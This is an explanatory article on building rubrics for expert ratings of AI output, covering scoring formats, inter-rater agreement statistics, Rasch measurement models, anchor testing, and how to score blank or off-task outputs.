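# Designing rubrics for experts who rate AI output: neighbouring scores, failed outputs and penalties for missing elements

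## What an expert rubric is and how agreement between raters is measured

A rubric is a set of written rules for what a rater should look for in a piece of work and how to score it. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and people who evaluate artificial intelligence now use them for output that has no answer key. Most tests of language models do have an answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models, and found that 81.3 percent scored at least some answers by exact match with a stored answer. Only 13.0 percent used human ratings for any part of the score, and 17.1 percent relied at least in part on a model grader, which is a language model that applies the scoring rules in place of a person.

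Exact matching works for a sum or a multiple-choice question, but not for a medical answer, a legal memo, a research proposal or a philosophical argument, because two good answers may share hardly a sentence. A fluent bad answer can also look fine to a lay reader. It takes training in the field to notice that a dose is unsafe for a patient with weak kidneys, or that a memo relies on an overruled case, so evaluators recruit experts. Because experts are expensive and they disagree, evaluators also give them a rubric.

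Benchmark builders use the resulting scores to compare models, as in HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. Safety evaluators use them to estimate how much a model could help someone carry out a dangerous procedure. Developers also use them to train models. The model writes answers, a grader scores them against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) demonstrate this use with *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for rubric grading. A badly written rubric does more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the model learns to write whatever the rubric rewards.

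### One proposal, scored three ways

Suppose an AI system has to write a one-page proposal for a study of whether cheap water filters reduce diarrhoea among young children. The proposal states a testable hypothesis, randomly assigns forty villages to receive filters now or a year later, names the outcome to count, and includes a budget. It does not explain why forty villages would be enough.

A rater can give the proposal a single overall score from 1 to 5. Each score has an anchor, a description of the work that earns it. The anchor for 3 might read "sound idea, but the design needs a substantial change", and the anchor for 4 "ready to fund after small corrections". The choice between these neighbouring anchors depends on whether adding the missing sample-size argument counts as a substantial change or a small correction. Suppose the rater chooses 3.

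A decomposed rubric splits quality into several scoring items, also called criteria, and combines their scores by a rule. With four items on a 1-to-5 scale, a rater might give 5 for the importance of the question, 3 for design, 4 for feasibility and 4 for clarity, an average of 4. The scale is ordinal, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3 but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Averaging the scores treats these steps as equal, though.

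A checklist replaces degrees of quality with yes/no items. Each item has a weight, which is the number of points it adds to or subtracts from the total.

| Scoring item | Weight | Present? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a testable hypothesis | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Includes a comparison group | 4 | yes | 4 |
| Justifies the sample size | 4 | no | 0 |
| Names the main outcome | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Gives a budget | 1 | yes | 1 |
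| Cites a study that does not exist | −3 | no | 0 |

*ExecRubrics* (2026) puts the general form compactly: a rubric is a list of pairs $(r_i, p_i)$, where $r_i$ describes an item and $p_i$ is its points, positive for merits and negative for faults. If $v_i$ is 1 when the item applies to the output and 0 when it does not, a common total is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i v_i}{\sum_{p_i>0} p_i}.$$

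Here that gives 10/14, or 71 percent. Rao and Callison-Burch use the same division and then cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

The same page has now received the middle score on one scale, a 4 out of 5 on another and 71 percent on the third, and no rater has made a mistake. The scores differ because each format lowers the score by a different amount for the missing justification. A rubric author who considers the justification a required element, meaning content that an acceptable proposal must contain, can lower the score further with a penalty or a gate. A penalty subtracts points for the omission. A gate caps the total or sets it to zero when one condition fails, regardless of the scores on other items.

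An output is invalid if a rater cannot rate its quality, as with a blank page, a refusal, or a good proposal on the wrong topic, such as office air filters. A score of 1 on the overall scale does not fit these outputs, because it describes a bad proposal on the requested topic. In Autorubric, a grader can answer "cannot assess" on an item, and the user chooses whether the software skips the item, gives it zero, gives it partial credit or fails it. The same output can get different totals depending on this setting.

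### A safety evaluation with an expert rubric

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has used rubrics that combine most of these devices. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes evaluations in which a model must write laboratory instructions that would take a human expert several hours. In the public example, the model must explain how to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the trait spread through pollen.

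Domain experts wrote a rubric that scores experimental plans from 0 to 10. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it, and the grader stops at the first level that the plan fails. A missing or irrelevant answer gets 0. Any plan that scores below 5 lacks a component the experiment needs to work, and a plan that scores 10 is almost certain to succeed. One omission can therefore give an otherwise excellent plan a low score. Pencharz and colleagues describe two plans that both score 2 because they lack the same component. With it, one would have scored 3 and the other 8. To tell such plans apart, the institute computes a second score from a flat checklist of all the requirements, worth 1 to 4 points each.

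A model grader scored every plan ten times and the institute reported the median. Human experts then regraded a small sample of the petunia plans that the model grader had passed as feasible, and they downgraded more than 70 percent of them. The plans came from 2024 models, so the figure is weak evidence about graders now, but the reason for the gap is more relevant. The rubric required a plan to name the vector, the DNA carrier for the new gene, and many plans mentioned only a generic one. The model grader tended to accept this, while the experts applied the wording strictly. Pencharz and colleagues saw this as a problem with the rubric, which should either state outright that a generic vector is wrong or, if the name doesn't matter, drop the requirement.

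### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how closely independent raters score the same outputs. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of outputs to which two raters give the same score. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three experts and a model grader judged the same answers item by item, and the experts' verdicts matched the grader's 80.1 percent of the time on average. How strong that agreement is depends on how often the verdicts would have matched by chance.

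Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for luck. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each score, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, two raters, A and B, score 50 proposals as 1 (weak), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong).

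| | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gives 1** | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| **A gives 2** | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| **A gives 3** | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | 15 | 20 | 15 | 50 |

The raters agree on the 30 of 50 proposals that lie on the diagonal, so $P_o = 0.60$. Each rater gives 30 percent of the proposals a 1, 40 percent a 2 and 30 percent a 3. Two raters who assigned scores at random in those proportions would agree with probability $0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$. Kappa is therefore $(0.60 - 0.34)/(1 - 0.34) = 0.39$.

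All 20 disagreements in this table are near misses, one step apart, and kappa counts each of them as a complete failure to agree. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that grades disagreements by size. In its usual quadratic form a one-step miss costs 1 and a two-step miss costs $2^2 = 4$, and

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average observed cost}}{\text{average cost expected by chance}}.$$

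The raters differed by one step on 20 of the 50 proposals, at a penalty of 1 each, so the average observed penalty is 0.40. If they scored at random in the same proportions, they would differ by one step 48 percent of the time and by two steps 18 percent of the time, for an expected penalty of $0.48 + 4 \times 0.18 = 1.20$. Weighted kappa is $1 - 0.40/1.20 = 0.67$.

Suppose instead that the raters agree on 5 proposals at score 1, 20 at score 2 and 5 at score 3, and that on the other 20, one rater gives a 1 and the other gives a 3. Each rater's totals stay the same.

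| | All misses one step | All misses two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.67 | −0.33 |

Percent agreement and plain kappa treat small and large disagreements between raters alike. Weighted kappa distinguishes them, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice affects the result. With linear weights, where a two-step miss counts as 2, the near-miss table gives 0.52 instead of 0.67. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) shows a similar spread in real data. Two observers rated a teacher on 35 items with a four-point scale and never differed by more than one step. Their kappa was 0.61, their linear kappa 0.68 and their quadratic kappa 0.77. Weighted kappa still seems useful for ordered scores, though critics cited in that paper think the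 weights are so arbitrary that researchers should avoid it altogether. Quadratic kappa can be high even when raters constantly confuse neighbouring anchors, so anyone studying that confusion also needs the plain counts. *MAASAI* (2026), which tests an AI system for astronomical data analysis, reports exact matches, matches within one point and quadratic kappa together. The first two can differ widely. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared a model grader with reference labels on 100 chatbot conversations, it gave the exact score on 38 to 58 percent of conversations, depending on the ordinal item, and came within one step on 85 to 93 percent.

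For total scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from raters and noise. *RubricsTree* (2026), an evaluation of AI health assistants, uses the ICC to compare total scores with those of six experts and uses kappa for single items. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) distinguishes an "absolute agreement" form, which requires raters to give the same score, from a "consistency" form, which allows a constant gap between them. Koo and Li also warn that a low ICC may only mean that the outputs were much alike.

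Rank correlation, such as Spearman's, ignores the score values and measures whether raters put the outputs in the same order. A rater who always scores one point below a colleague has a perfect rank correlation with that colleague, though the two never give the same score. The consistency form of the ICC is also 1 in that case. Quadratic kappa would be about 0.66 for 50 outputs whose scores have a variance of 1, by a formula in de Raadt and colleagues. The constant gap is harmless when ranking models, but it could change whether a laboratory plan clears a threshold of 5.

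Researchers disagree about what counts as good agreement. They commonly label a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". McHugh (2012), in *Interrater Reliability*, thinks these labels are far too generous for health research and treats anything under 0.60 as inadequate. McHugh also discusses a laboratory study in which human and automated readings agreed on 94.2 percent of samples but kappa was only 0.555. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 87 percent, which happens when nearly all samples fall in one category. McHugh recommends reporting both percent agreement and kappa. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that the usual labels have no special authority for AI evaluation and proposes minimum values for Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles any number of raters and missing ratings. The minimums rise with the stakes,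 from 0.67 for exploratory work to 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents in Caban's survey, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic.

A fixed minimum for agreement doesn't account for how hard the judgement is. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) instead compares a model grader's kappa with the ten pairwise kappas among five human annotators. This is a fairer test, but matching the annotators means little if they barely agree with one another.

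### Reliability and validity

All these statistics measure reliability, the extent to which raters agree. Validity is a separate property, which a score has if it measures the construct, the quality that the benchmark is meant to measure. Scientific merit is one such construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes constructs as theoretical quantities that nobody can measure directly in the way one measures a person's height. Two raters who scored the water-filter proposal by counting its words would agree perfectly but learn nothing about its merit. Scores that are mostly noise cannot track merit, but removing the noise does not guarantee that the scores measure merit. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4 percent of the benchmark papers offered evidence of construct validity.

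The rubrics in *Into the Unknown* (2026) worked best on conditions that somebody could write down in advance. Scientists set research directions for AI systems, and the rubrics for judging the resulting papers were written before the scientists had read any of them. Rubric-based grading matched the experts in all 41 judgements of whether a paper had met its set direction. The rubrics also covered 97 percent of the major weaknesses that the experts raised as reviewers, and the grading agreed with the experts on 80 percent of those. For scientific quality and impact, coverage fell to 89 percent and agreement to 69 percent, with wide margins of error.

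Some rubric scores can be checked against real-world results. For the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models wrote laboratory protocols, graders scored them on the institute's ten-point feasibility rubric, and researchers tested selected protocols in a laboratory. If a high-scoring protocol works there, that is evidence that high scores reflect feasibility, which agreement between raters cannot provide. Few legal memos or philosophical arguments can be tested this way, so the validity of their scores depends more on the rubric's wording.

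Three choices in that wording come up in almost every expert rubric. The first is how many scores the scale should have, given that raters must tell each one from its neighbours. The second is what a rater should record when the output is blank, a refusal or an answer to some other task. The third is how many points an output should lose when a required element is missing.

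## Why raters confuse neighbouring scores: the measurement theory

Two experts can read the water-filter proposal with equal care, yet one gives it a 3 and the other a 4. The standard explanation in psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and judgements, is that the proposal's quality lies on a continuous scale, but each rater perceives it with some error and must then choose one of a few scores. An output near the boundary between two scores can easily get either one.

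### Noise and thresholds

Call the output's quality $q$ and the severity of rater $j$, meaning how strict that rater is overall, $s_j$. The rater perceives $q - s_j$ plus random noise, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. On a 1-to-5 scale, four thresholds $t_1 < t_2 < t_3 < t_4$ cut the line into scores. The rater gives score $k$ when the perceived quality falls between $t_{k-1}$ and $t_k$, so

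$$P(\text{score}=k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t_k - q + s_j}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t_{k-1} - q + s_j}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The lowest score has no lower limit, and the highest has no upper limit.

Put the thresholds one unit apart, at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and let the noise be half a unit. An output with quality 0 sits in the middle of score 3. A rater of average severity gives it a 3 unless the error exceeds half a unit, which is one standard deviation. That rater therefore gives a 3 about 68.3 percent of the time, a 2 or a 4 about 15.7 percent of the time each, and almost never a 1 or a 5. Two such raters match if both give a 3, both a 2 or both a 4:

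$$0.683^2 + 2 \times 0.157^2 \approx 0.52.$$

An output with quality 0.5 is on the boundary between scores 3 and 4. A rater gives it each of those scores with a probability of 47.7 percent, and gives it a 2 or a 5 with a probability of 2.3 percent each. Two raters give the same score with probability $2 \times 0.477^2 + 2 \times 0.023^2 \approx 0.46$.

So two competent raters with the same standards disagree about half the time, almost always by a single step. They differ by two or more steps only about 5 percent of the time. If one rater is instead stricter by half a unit, agreement on the output in the middle of score 3 drops from 52 to 40 percent.

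The next table shows results for different noise levels and distances between thresholds, without accounting for the ends of the scale. The last column gives the average for outputs spread evenly along the line.

| Distance between thresholds | Noise | Same score, middle of a category | Same score, on a boundary | Same score, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 52% | 46% | 49% |
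| 2 | 0.5 | 91% | 50% | 72% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 91% | 50% | 72% |

The last two rows match because agreement depends only on the ratio of the two quantities. Halving the noise is still better than doubling the width of each category, because wider categories lose distinctions between outputs. Neither change can raise agreement above 50 percent for an output on a boundary, where each rater is equally likely to choose either category. Wider categories increase overall agreement because fewer outputs lie near a boundary.

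### The Rasch models

Researchers who fit a model of this kind to real ratings often use one from the family named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. These models compare each score with the one just below it. In the rating scale model, which Andrich (1978) set out in *A rating formulation for ordered response categories*,

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = q - d_i - \tau_k.$$

The term $d_i$ is how hard it is to score well on item $i$. The threshold $\tau_k$ is the point at which scores $k-1$ and $k$ are equally likely, after adjusting for the item's difficulty. All the terms are in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. An output one logit above a threshold is about 2.7 times as likely to get the higher of the two scores as the lower.

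The noise has no separate symbol here because the logit unit already includes it, so a one-logit gap is narrower than it may look. With thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 logits, an output in the middle of score 3 gets a 3 only 40 percent of the time, and two raters give it the same score 29 percent of the time.

Andrich's model uses the same set of thresholds for every item. *A Rasch model for partial credit scoring* (Masters, 1982) lets the thresholds differ between items, so $\tau_k$ becomes $\tau_{ik}$. A decomposed rubric usually needs this flexibility, because moving from 3 to 4 may take a light edit for clarity but a new study for design. Linacre shows in *The Partial Credit Model and the One-Item Rating Scale Model* that the two models are equivalent when there is only one item, so either can be used for a single overall score.

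Wright and Masters (1982), in *Rating Scale Analysis*, explain the thresholds as steps. In their example, $\sqrt{9.0/0.3 - 5}$, a pupil earns one point for the division, a second for the subtraction and a third for the square root. A later step may be easier than an earlier one, but the pupil must complete the earlier one first. Verhelst and Verstralen, in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, argue that the mathematics does not justify reading the parameters as step difficulties. Their view is safer for most expert rubrics, because an expert who gives a 4 has usually judged the whole output at once instead of working up through 2 and 3.

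The many-facet model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989, adds the rater. Counting scores from 0 to $M$, the probability of score $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{\exp \sum_{m=1}^{k} (q - d_i - s_j - \tau_m)}{\sum_{h=0}^{M} \exp \sum_{m=1}^{h} (q - d_i - s_j - \tau_m)},$$

where the sum for score 0 is zero. Fitting it to a table of ratings gives an estimate of each output's quality after allowing for who rated it. Without that allowance, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, a model with a lenient judge can outrank a better one with a strict judge. The correction works only if severity stays put, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that it can drift over time. It can also depend on the form. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness on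 ten items, then reversed the order of the items. Four of the nine became significantly stricter.

Some disagreement remains after the statistical model has accounted for severity, item difficulty and thresholds. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using 1,600 machine-written news summaries that eight people and 17 small open-weight language models had scored from 1 to 5. They called a rating task hard if the scores stayed unusually far from the statistical model's predictions. For coherence, 57 percent of the tasks were hard for people and 35 percent were hard for the language models. For consistency with the source article, 51 percent were hard for people and 75 percent for the language models. People and these language models therefore struggled with different outputs, so a rubric author who tests anchors only on model graders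 could miss where human experts get confused.

### Three causes of confusion

Raters may simply have more scores than they can tell apart. *Category Ordering and their Utility*, a short methods note, lists this among the reasons why people use a scale differently from the way its author intended. In the threshold model, this means the cut points are too close together for the amount of noise. In a 2003 study by Smith, Wakely and colleagues (cited in Linacre's *Guidelines for Rating Scales and Andrich Thresholds*, 1997), 330 schoolchildren rated their confidence in their own writing on a 10-point scale, but a 4-point scale represented their answers better. The shorter scale worked in much the same way with 668 other pupils. Model graders may also use fewer scores than the scale offers. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) warns that one model may use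 all five scores where another effectively uses three.

Even a scale with few scores can confuse raters if its anchors differ only by degree words. Suppose a 3 is "somewhat complete" and a 4 is "largely complete". One expert allows a largely complete proposal to lack two components, while another allows only one. A proposal that lacks two will get a 4 from the first and a 3 from the second every time, even if both perceive it without noise. *Rating Scales and Shared Meaning* attributes such individual uses of a scale to the lack of clear, shared definitions. A severity term can correct for the stricter expert only if that expert is stricter by the same amount at every threshold. If the two differ only over "largely", the correction will distort their other scores.

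Language models have a related problem when a rubric uses a degree word such as "good" without saying what the text should be compared with. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found, within two rubrics, that model graders matched human raters most closely where the description of a level referred to something visible in the text. They matched less closely where its meaning seemed to depend on the raters' habits or on the population of texts. For example, "good" cohesion in an English learner's essay is different from good cohesion in a newspaper column. The study could not rule out other explanations, such as a tendency to avoid top scores.

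The third cause is an anchor that mixes two qualities. Suppose a 3 is "an original question, but unclear writing" and a 4 is "a sound design with small gaps". A proposal can fit both descriptions, so raters no longer have a single $q$ to perceive. If the proposal deserves a 4 for design and a 2 for writing, a rater who gives design three quarters of the weight arrives at 3.5, and one who gives writing three quarters arrives at 2.5. More training on the wording won't settle this, because both raters already understand it. The rubric's author has to split the anchor into two scoring items or state which quality takes priority.

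Rubric designers can tell the causes apart by having each rater score some outputs again a few weeks later, without seeing the first scores. If raters change their own scores near a boundary, the scale is probably too fine. If they repeat their own scores but differ from their colleagues, they probably read the anchors differently. If they differ mainly on outputs that are strong in one respect and weak in another, the anchors probably mix qualities. The results are easier to interpret for AI output than for employees, the subject of much of the older research on rating scales, because a stored output stays the same. Finley (1975), in *The Effects of Scale Continuity and Behavioral Anchor Specificity*, notes that a worker's second rating may differ because the work has changed.

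### Checking a scale against real ratings

After raters have used a scale, its designer can fit a Rasch model to their ratings to see which scores work as intended. In his guidelines, Linacre lists eight checks and illustrates them with 105 creativity ratings, on a nine-point scale, that the psychologist J. P. Guilford published in 1954. In the table, "measured quality" is the model's estimate in logits.

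| Linacre's guideline | Guilford's creativity ratings |
|---|---|
| At least 10 ratings for each score | Six of the nine scores had between 3 and 8 |
| A regular distribution of ratings | Raters gave a 3, 5 or 7 in 77 of 105 cases |
| Average measured quality rises with the score | It fell from −0.04 at score 5 to −0.46 at score 6 |
| Outfit, an index of surprising ratings, below 2 (1 is expected) | 4.1 at score 6 |
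| Thresholds rise | They went up and down: −0.64, −2.32, 0.83, −1.48 and so on |
| Scores predict measured quality, and the reverse | Outputs scored 6 should have averaged 0.17 |
| Thresholds at least 1.4 logits apart | Not met, because they were out of order |
| Thresholds less than 5 logits apart | Met |

The raters avoided the even numbers, so the nine-point scale worked more like a poor five-point one. By contrast, *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports a well-functioning four-category questionnaire scale, with thresholds at −3.59, 0.04 and 3.55, thousands of responses in each category, and averages that rise steadily from −5.46 to 4.77.

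The minimum is ten because the model estimates a threshold from how often raters used the two scores on either side of it, and three ratings provide little information about that. Colvin and Gorgun, in *Collapsing Scale Categories*, add that stable estimates may need 25 or even 100 ratings per score when raters use the scores unevenly. Many expert evaluations of AI have too few ratings for this, particularly at the top and bottom of the scale.

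The figure of 1.4 logits comes from treating a score of 0, 1 or 2 as the number of "yes" answers to two independent questions of equal difficulty. If each has a probability $p$ of a yes, the three scores have probabilities $(1-p)^2$, $2p(1-p)$ and $p^2$. Scores 0 and 1 are equally likely when the odds of a yes are 1 to 2, and scores 1 and 2 when they are 2 to 1. These two points are the thresholds between scores, and they are $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$ logits apart. At that spacing, the middle score can reach a probability of 50 percent. If the thresholds are further apart, the scale carries at least as much information as two separate yes/no questions. The required gap shrinks as the number of scores grows. For a five-point scale, Linacre's general formula gives gaps of about 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0 logits between the four thresholds.

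Thresholds are called disordered when they fall where they should rise. The cut points $t_k$ in the first model can't be disordered, but the Rasch thresholds $\tau_k$ can. Each $\tau_k$ marks where two neighbouring scores are equally likely, and these points can swap places when a score covers a very narrow range. Suppose the anchor for 3 covers only 0.4 of a unit, the ranges for 2 and 4 are wide, and the noise is again half a unit. Even an output in the exact middle of the range for 3 gets a 3 only 31 percent of the time, against 34 percent each for 2 and 4, so 3 is never the most likely score for any output.

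Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Linacre considers rising averages essential for accuracy, but rising thresholds only helpful, and only for predicting how the scale will work with the next sample. He notes that disordered thresholds do not show that the scores are in the wrong order. Sachdeva and Boudol take disordered thresholds as a sign of a badly calibrated scale. For an expert rubric, Linacre's priorities seem right. If outputs scored 3 are on average better than those scored 2 and worse than those scored 4, a narrow 3 is still informative and may mark a distinction that somebody needs.

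Raters can agree closely on an item even when its thresholds are disordered. The nine language models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 on the item about violence, although its thresholds followed no clear order. Human raters had trouble with the same format. The hate-speech data came from 11,143 people, who answered items that mostly had five possible responses. To get a usable scale, the researchers kept four responses for two items, three for another, and two for the items on status, dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

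Merging scores in this way is the usual remedy. It suits a scale that is too fine, and it can remove a boundary that raters interpret differently. It does little for an anchor that mixes two qualities, because the merged score still mixes them. Winsteps' *Table 8.1 Rating (or partial credit) scale statistics*, from the manual of a Rasch software package, gives two rules for deciding what to merge. Under classical test theory, the best grouping is the one that gives the most reliable totals, while Rasch theory requires each remaining score to stand for a higher level of quality than the one below it. Linacre adds that every merger loses information and that the decision should depend on why the scale's author wanted separate scores. For example, merging "would fail in the laboratory" with "would work after small changes" could improve the statistics, but the rubric would no longer separate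 failed outputs from fixable ones.

Merging old scores is also different from giving raters a shorter scale. Colvin and Gorgun studied whether responses recoded from nine categories to five are comparable with responses from people who saw only five. Raters who see fewer anchors may draw the boundaries between scores differently, so a revised rubric needs a new trial.

### Testing anchors before anyone uses them

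An author can find some of these faults before collecting any scores. In 1963 the psychologists Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall proposed a way to build what are now called behaviourally anchored rating scales. Each anchor describes something a person did or might do, instead of using a word such as "good". People who know the job collect examples of effective and ineffective work and group them into dimensions, such as planning or care for patients. The author then shuffles the examples, and new judges try to sort them back into the dimensions. Smith and Kendall called this step retranslation, after the practice of checking a translation by translating it back. According to Finley, a scale is kept only if the judges clearly distinguished its examples from those of other dimensions.

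This step tests whether an example mixes qualities. If half the judges file it under planning and half under communication, it probably describes both. To check the levels, judges then rate how effective each remaining example is, and the author discards those whose ratings vary widely. Authors commonly require 50 to 75 percent agreement on the sorting and a standard deviation below 1.5 on the effectiveness ratings. The second limit is loose for neighbouring anchors. On a seven-point scale, two examples whose averages differ by one point could both pass even if many judges put them in the opposite order.

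For an AI rubric, the author could remove the numbers from the five anchors, shuffle the anchors and ask experts who did not help write them to restore the order. Degree words would pass this test easily, since everyone knows that "largely" is more than "somewhat", so the experts should also match real outputs to the anchors. Replacing "largely complete" with "names the outcome and the comparison group but does not justify the sample size" gives them specific features to look for in each output.

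The evidence for behavioural anchors is favourable but modest. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* (1974) had pairs of supervisors in two hospitals rate 24 groups of nurses with a Smith and Kendall behavioural scale and with a simpler numerical one. Raters agreed slightly more and were slightly more confident with the behavioural scale. *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues, 2017) links such scales to better reliability and less bias in job interviews, but describes them as slow and expensive to build. To reduce the cost, the researchers collected examples from 68 people online.

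Another design keeps the anchors shuffled during rating. In the mixed standard scale, which Finley describes from work by Blanz and Ghiselli, each quality has a high, a middle and a low description, scattered among those for other qualities. For each description, the rater marks whether the person being rated is better, worse or a match. Three descriptions with three possible answers each allow 27 combinations, but only seven make sense. A rater who marks someone as better than the high description and worse than the low one has clearly made a mistake. The scale's designer can count such mistakes by rater and by quality, which shows where the anchors fail. In Blanz's data, ratings with fewer mistakes also correlated more strongly with test scores.

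*Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) calls this error "adjacent confusion" in model graders and tries to reduce it during scoring. Before the model settles on a score for an essay, it must explain why the essay should not get the score just below or just above. Human experts could answer the same two questions in writing, and their answers would show the rubric's author which words they relied on.

### When more scores are worth having

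A good argument against short scales is that a coarse score discards information, and an evaluator who averages many ratings can recover fine differences that no single rater perceives reliably. Two outputs with qualities of −0.4 and 0.4 on the scale from the worked example both belong in score 3. Without noise, every rater would give both a 3, and no number of raters could separate them. With noise of half a unit, the better output gets more 4s and fewer 2s, so the averages settle near 2.6 and 3.4.

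The next table gives the size of the gain under the same model, with noise $\sigma = 0.5$. Each score stands for the middle of its range, and the error is the root-mean-square distance between the score and the output's true quality. For one rating and thresholds $w$ apart, the error is $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + w^2/12}$.

| Distance between thresholds | Exact agreement | Error of one rating | Error of the mean of 25 ratings |
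|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 49% | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.76 | 0.20 |

Merging neighbouring scores on a scale raises agreement between raters but can make their ratings less accurate, even when each output has only one rater. Low exact agreement is therefore a weak reason to shorten a scale if the evaluator only wants averages.

The returns diminish quickly, however. Reducing the distance between thresholds from two units to one removes about a quarter of the error in a single rating, and halving it again removes only a tenth. That last gain disappears if the extra scores make raters less consistent and the noise rises from 0.5 to 0.56. Linacre's later article, *Optimizing rating scale category effectiveness*, also questions whether the extra information in a finer scale improves precision, and experiments that vary the number of scale points can test this.

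Averaging also works only when errors differ from rater to rater. If every expert misreads an anchor in the same way, the average will contain the full error. This matters most for repeated runs of one model grader. For instance, the AI Security Institute's median of ten runs could not correct its grader's tendency to accept a generic vector.

Finally, the scores must be suitable for averaging. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* argues that treating ordered scores as equally spaced can reverse the estimated effects, and that more data cannot fix this. However, Andrich showed that scoring the categories with successive whole numbers is justified if every threshold separates better from worse outputs equally sharply, even if the thresholds are unevenly spaced. A scale with one vague threshold and three precise ones does not meet that condition.

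## Why a complete failure differs from a very low score: the argument

In the threshold model, every output has some quality $q$, which raters perceive with noise. A blank page has no such quality, so a rater who gives it a 1 wrongly records it as a poor proposal. A rater could judge the quality of the good proposal about office air filters, but only as a study of air filters, and the question on the form is about water filters.

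An evaluator who gives all these outputs a 1 uses the same number to record whether the system did the task and how well it did it. The average score then depends on both how often the system fails and how good its work is otherwise, and readers can't work out either from the average alone.

Medical statisticians have argued about the same problem for decades. Suppose a trial measures patients' quality of life after two years, and some of them die before then. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, argues that a dead patient's quality of life is undefined rather than merely unrecorded, and marks it with an asterisk. Giving it a number assumes that we know how to weigh poor quality of life against death, and patients would weigh them differently. Rubin sees the same structure in the final test scores of pupils who drop out of school and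 the wages of people without jobs. The statistician Edward Korn suggested giving the dead the lowest possible score. Rubin (2006), in *Rejoinder*, replied that this mixes an estimate of the treatment's effect with a judgement about the value of death.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose systems A and B each write ten proposals, and an expert scores them from 1 to 5. System A gets four 5s and four 3s, and its other two outputs are blank. System B gets four 4s and six 3s.

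| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mean score of valid outputs | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Mean score with failures counted as 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Someone who sees only the last row would conclude that the systems are equally good. Readers who also see the first two rows can reach different conclusions. A researcher who reads every proposal before using it would probably choose A, because a blank page only means making another attempt. If the failures are random, A needs 1.25 attempts on average to produce a valid proposal. A company that feeds the output into another program without checking it would probably choose B. It still should not assume that B never fails, because a system that fails on 26 percent of tasks has about a 5 percent chance of completing ten in a row. A's developer needs to find out why the pages are blank, while B's developer needs to improve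 the proposals.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the outputs is valid, the valid ones average $\mu$, and each failure counts as $f$, the overall mean is

$$\pi\mu + (1-\pi)f.$$

For A this is $3.2 + 0.2f$. The two systems tie only because $f$ is 1. If failures count as 0, A's average falls to 3.2 and B ranks higher. A third system that wrote six perfect proposals and failed four times would also average 3.4 with $f=1$, although it has little in common with B.

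### Effects on percentages and on agreement

If a failure counts as 1 on a 1-to-5 scale and an evaluator converts scores to percentages by dividing by 5, a system that returns only blank pages gets 20 percent. A blank page would get 0 of 14 points on the six-item checklist for the water-filter proposal, so combining the two formats would give it credit from the scale alone. Subtracting 1 from each score and dividing by 4 removes this credit. A and B then get 60 percent instead of 68. But the worst valid proposal now also gets zero, so the conversion still doesn't distinguish it from a blank page.

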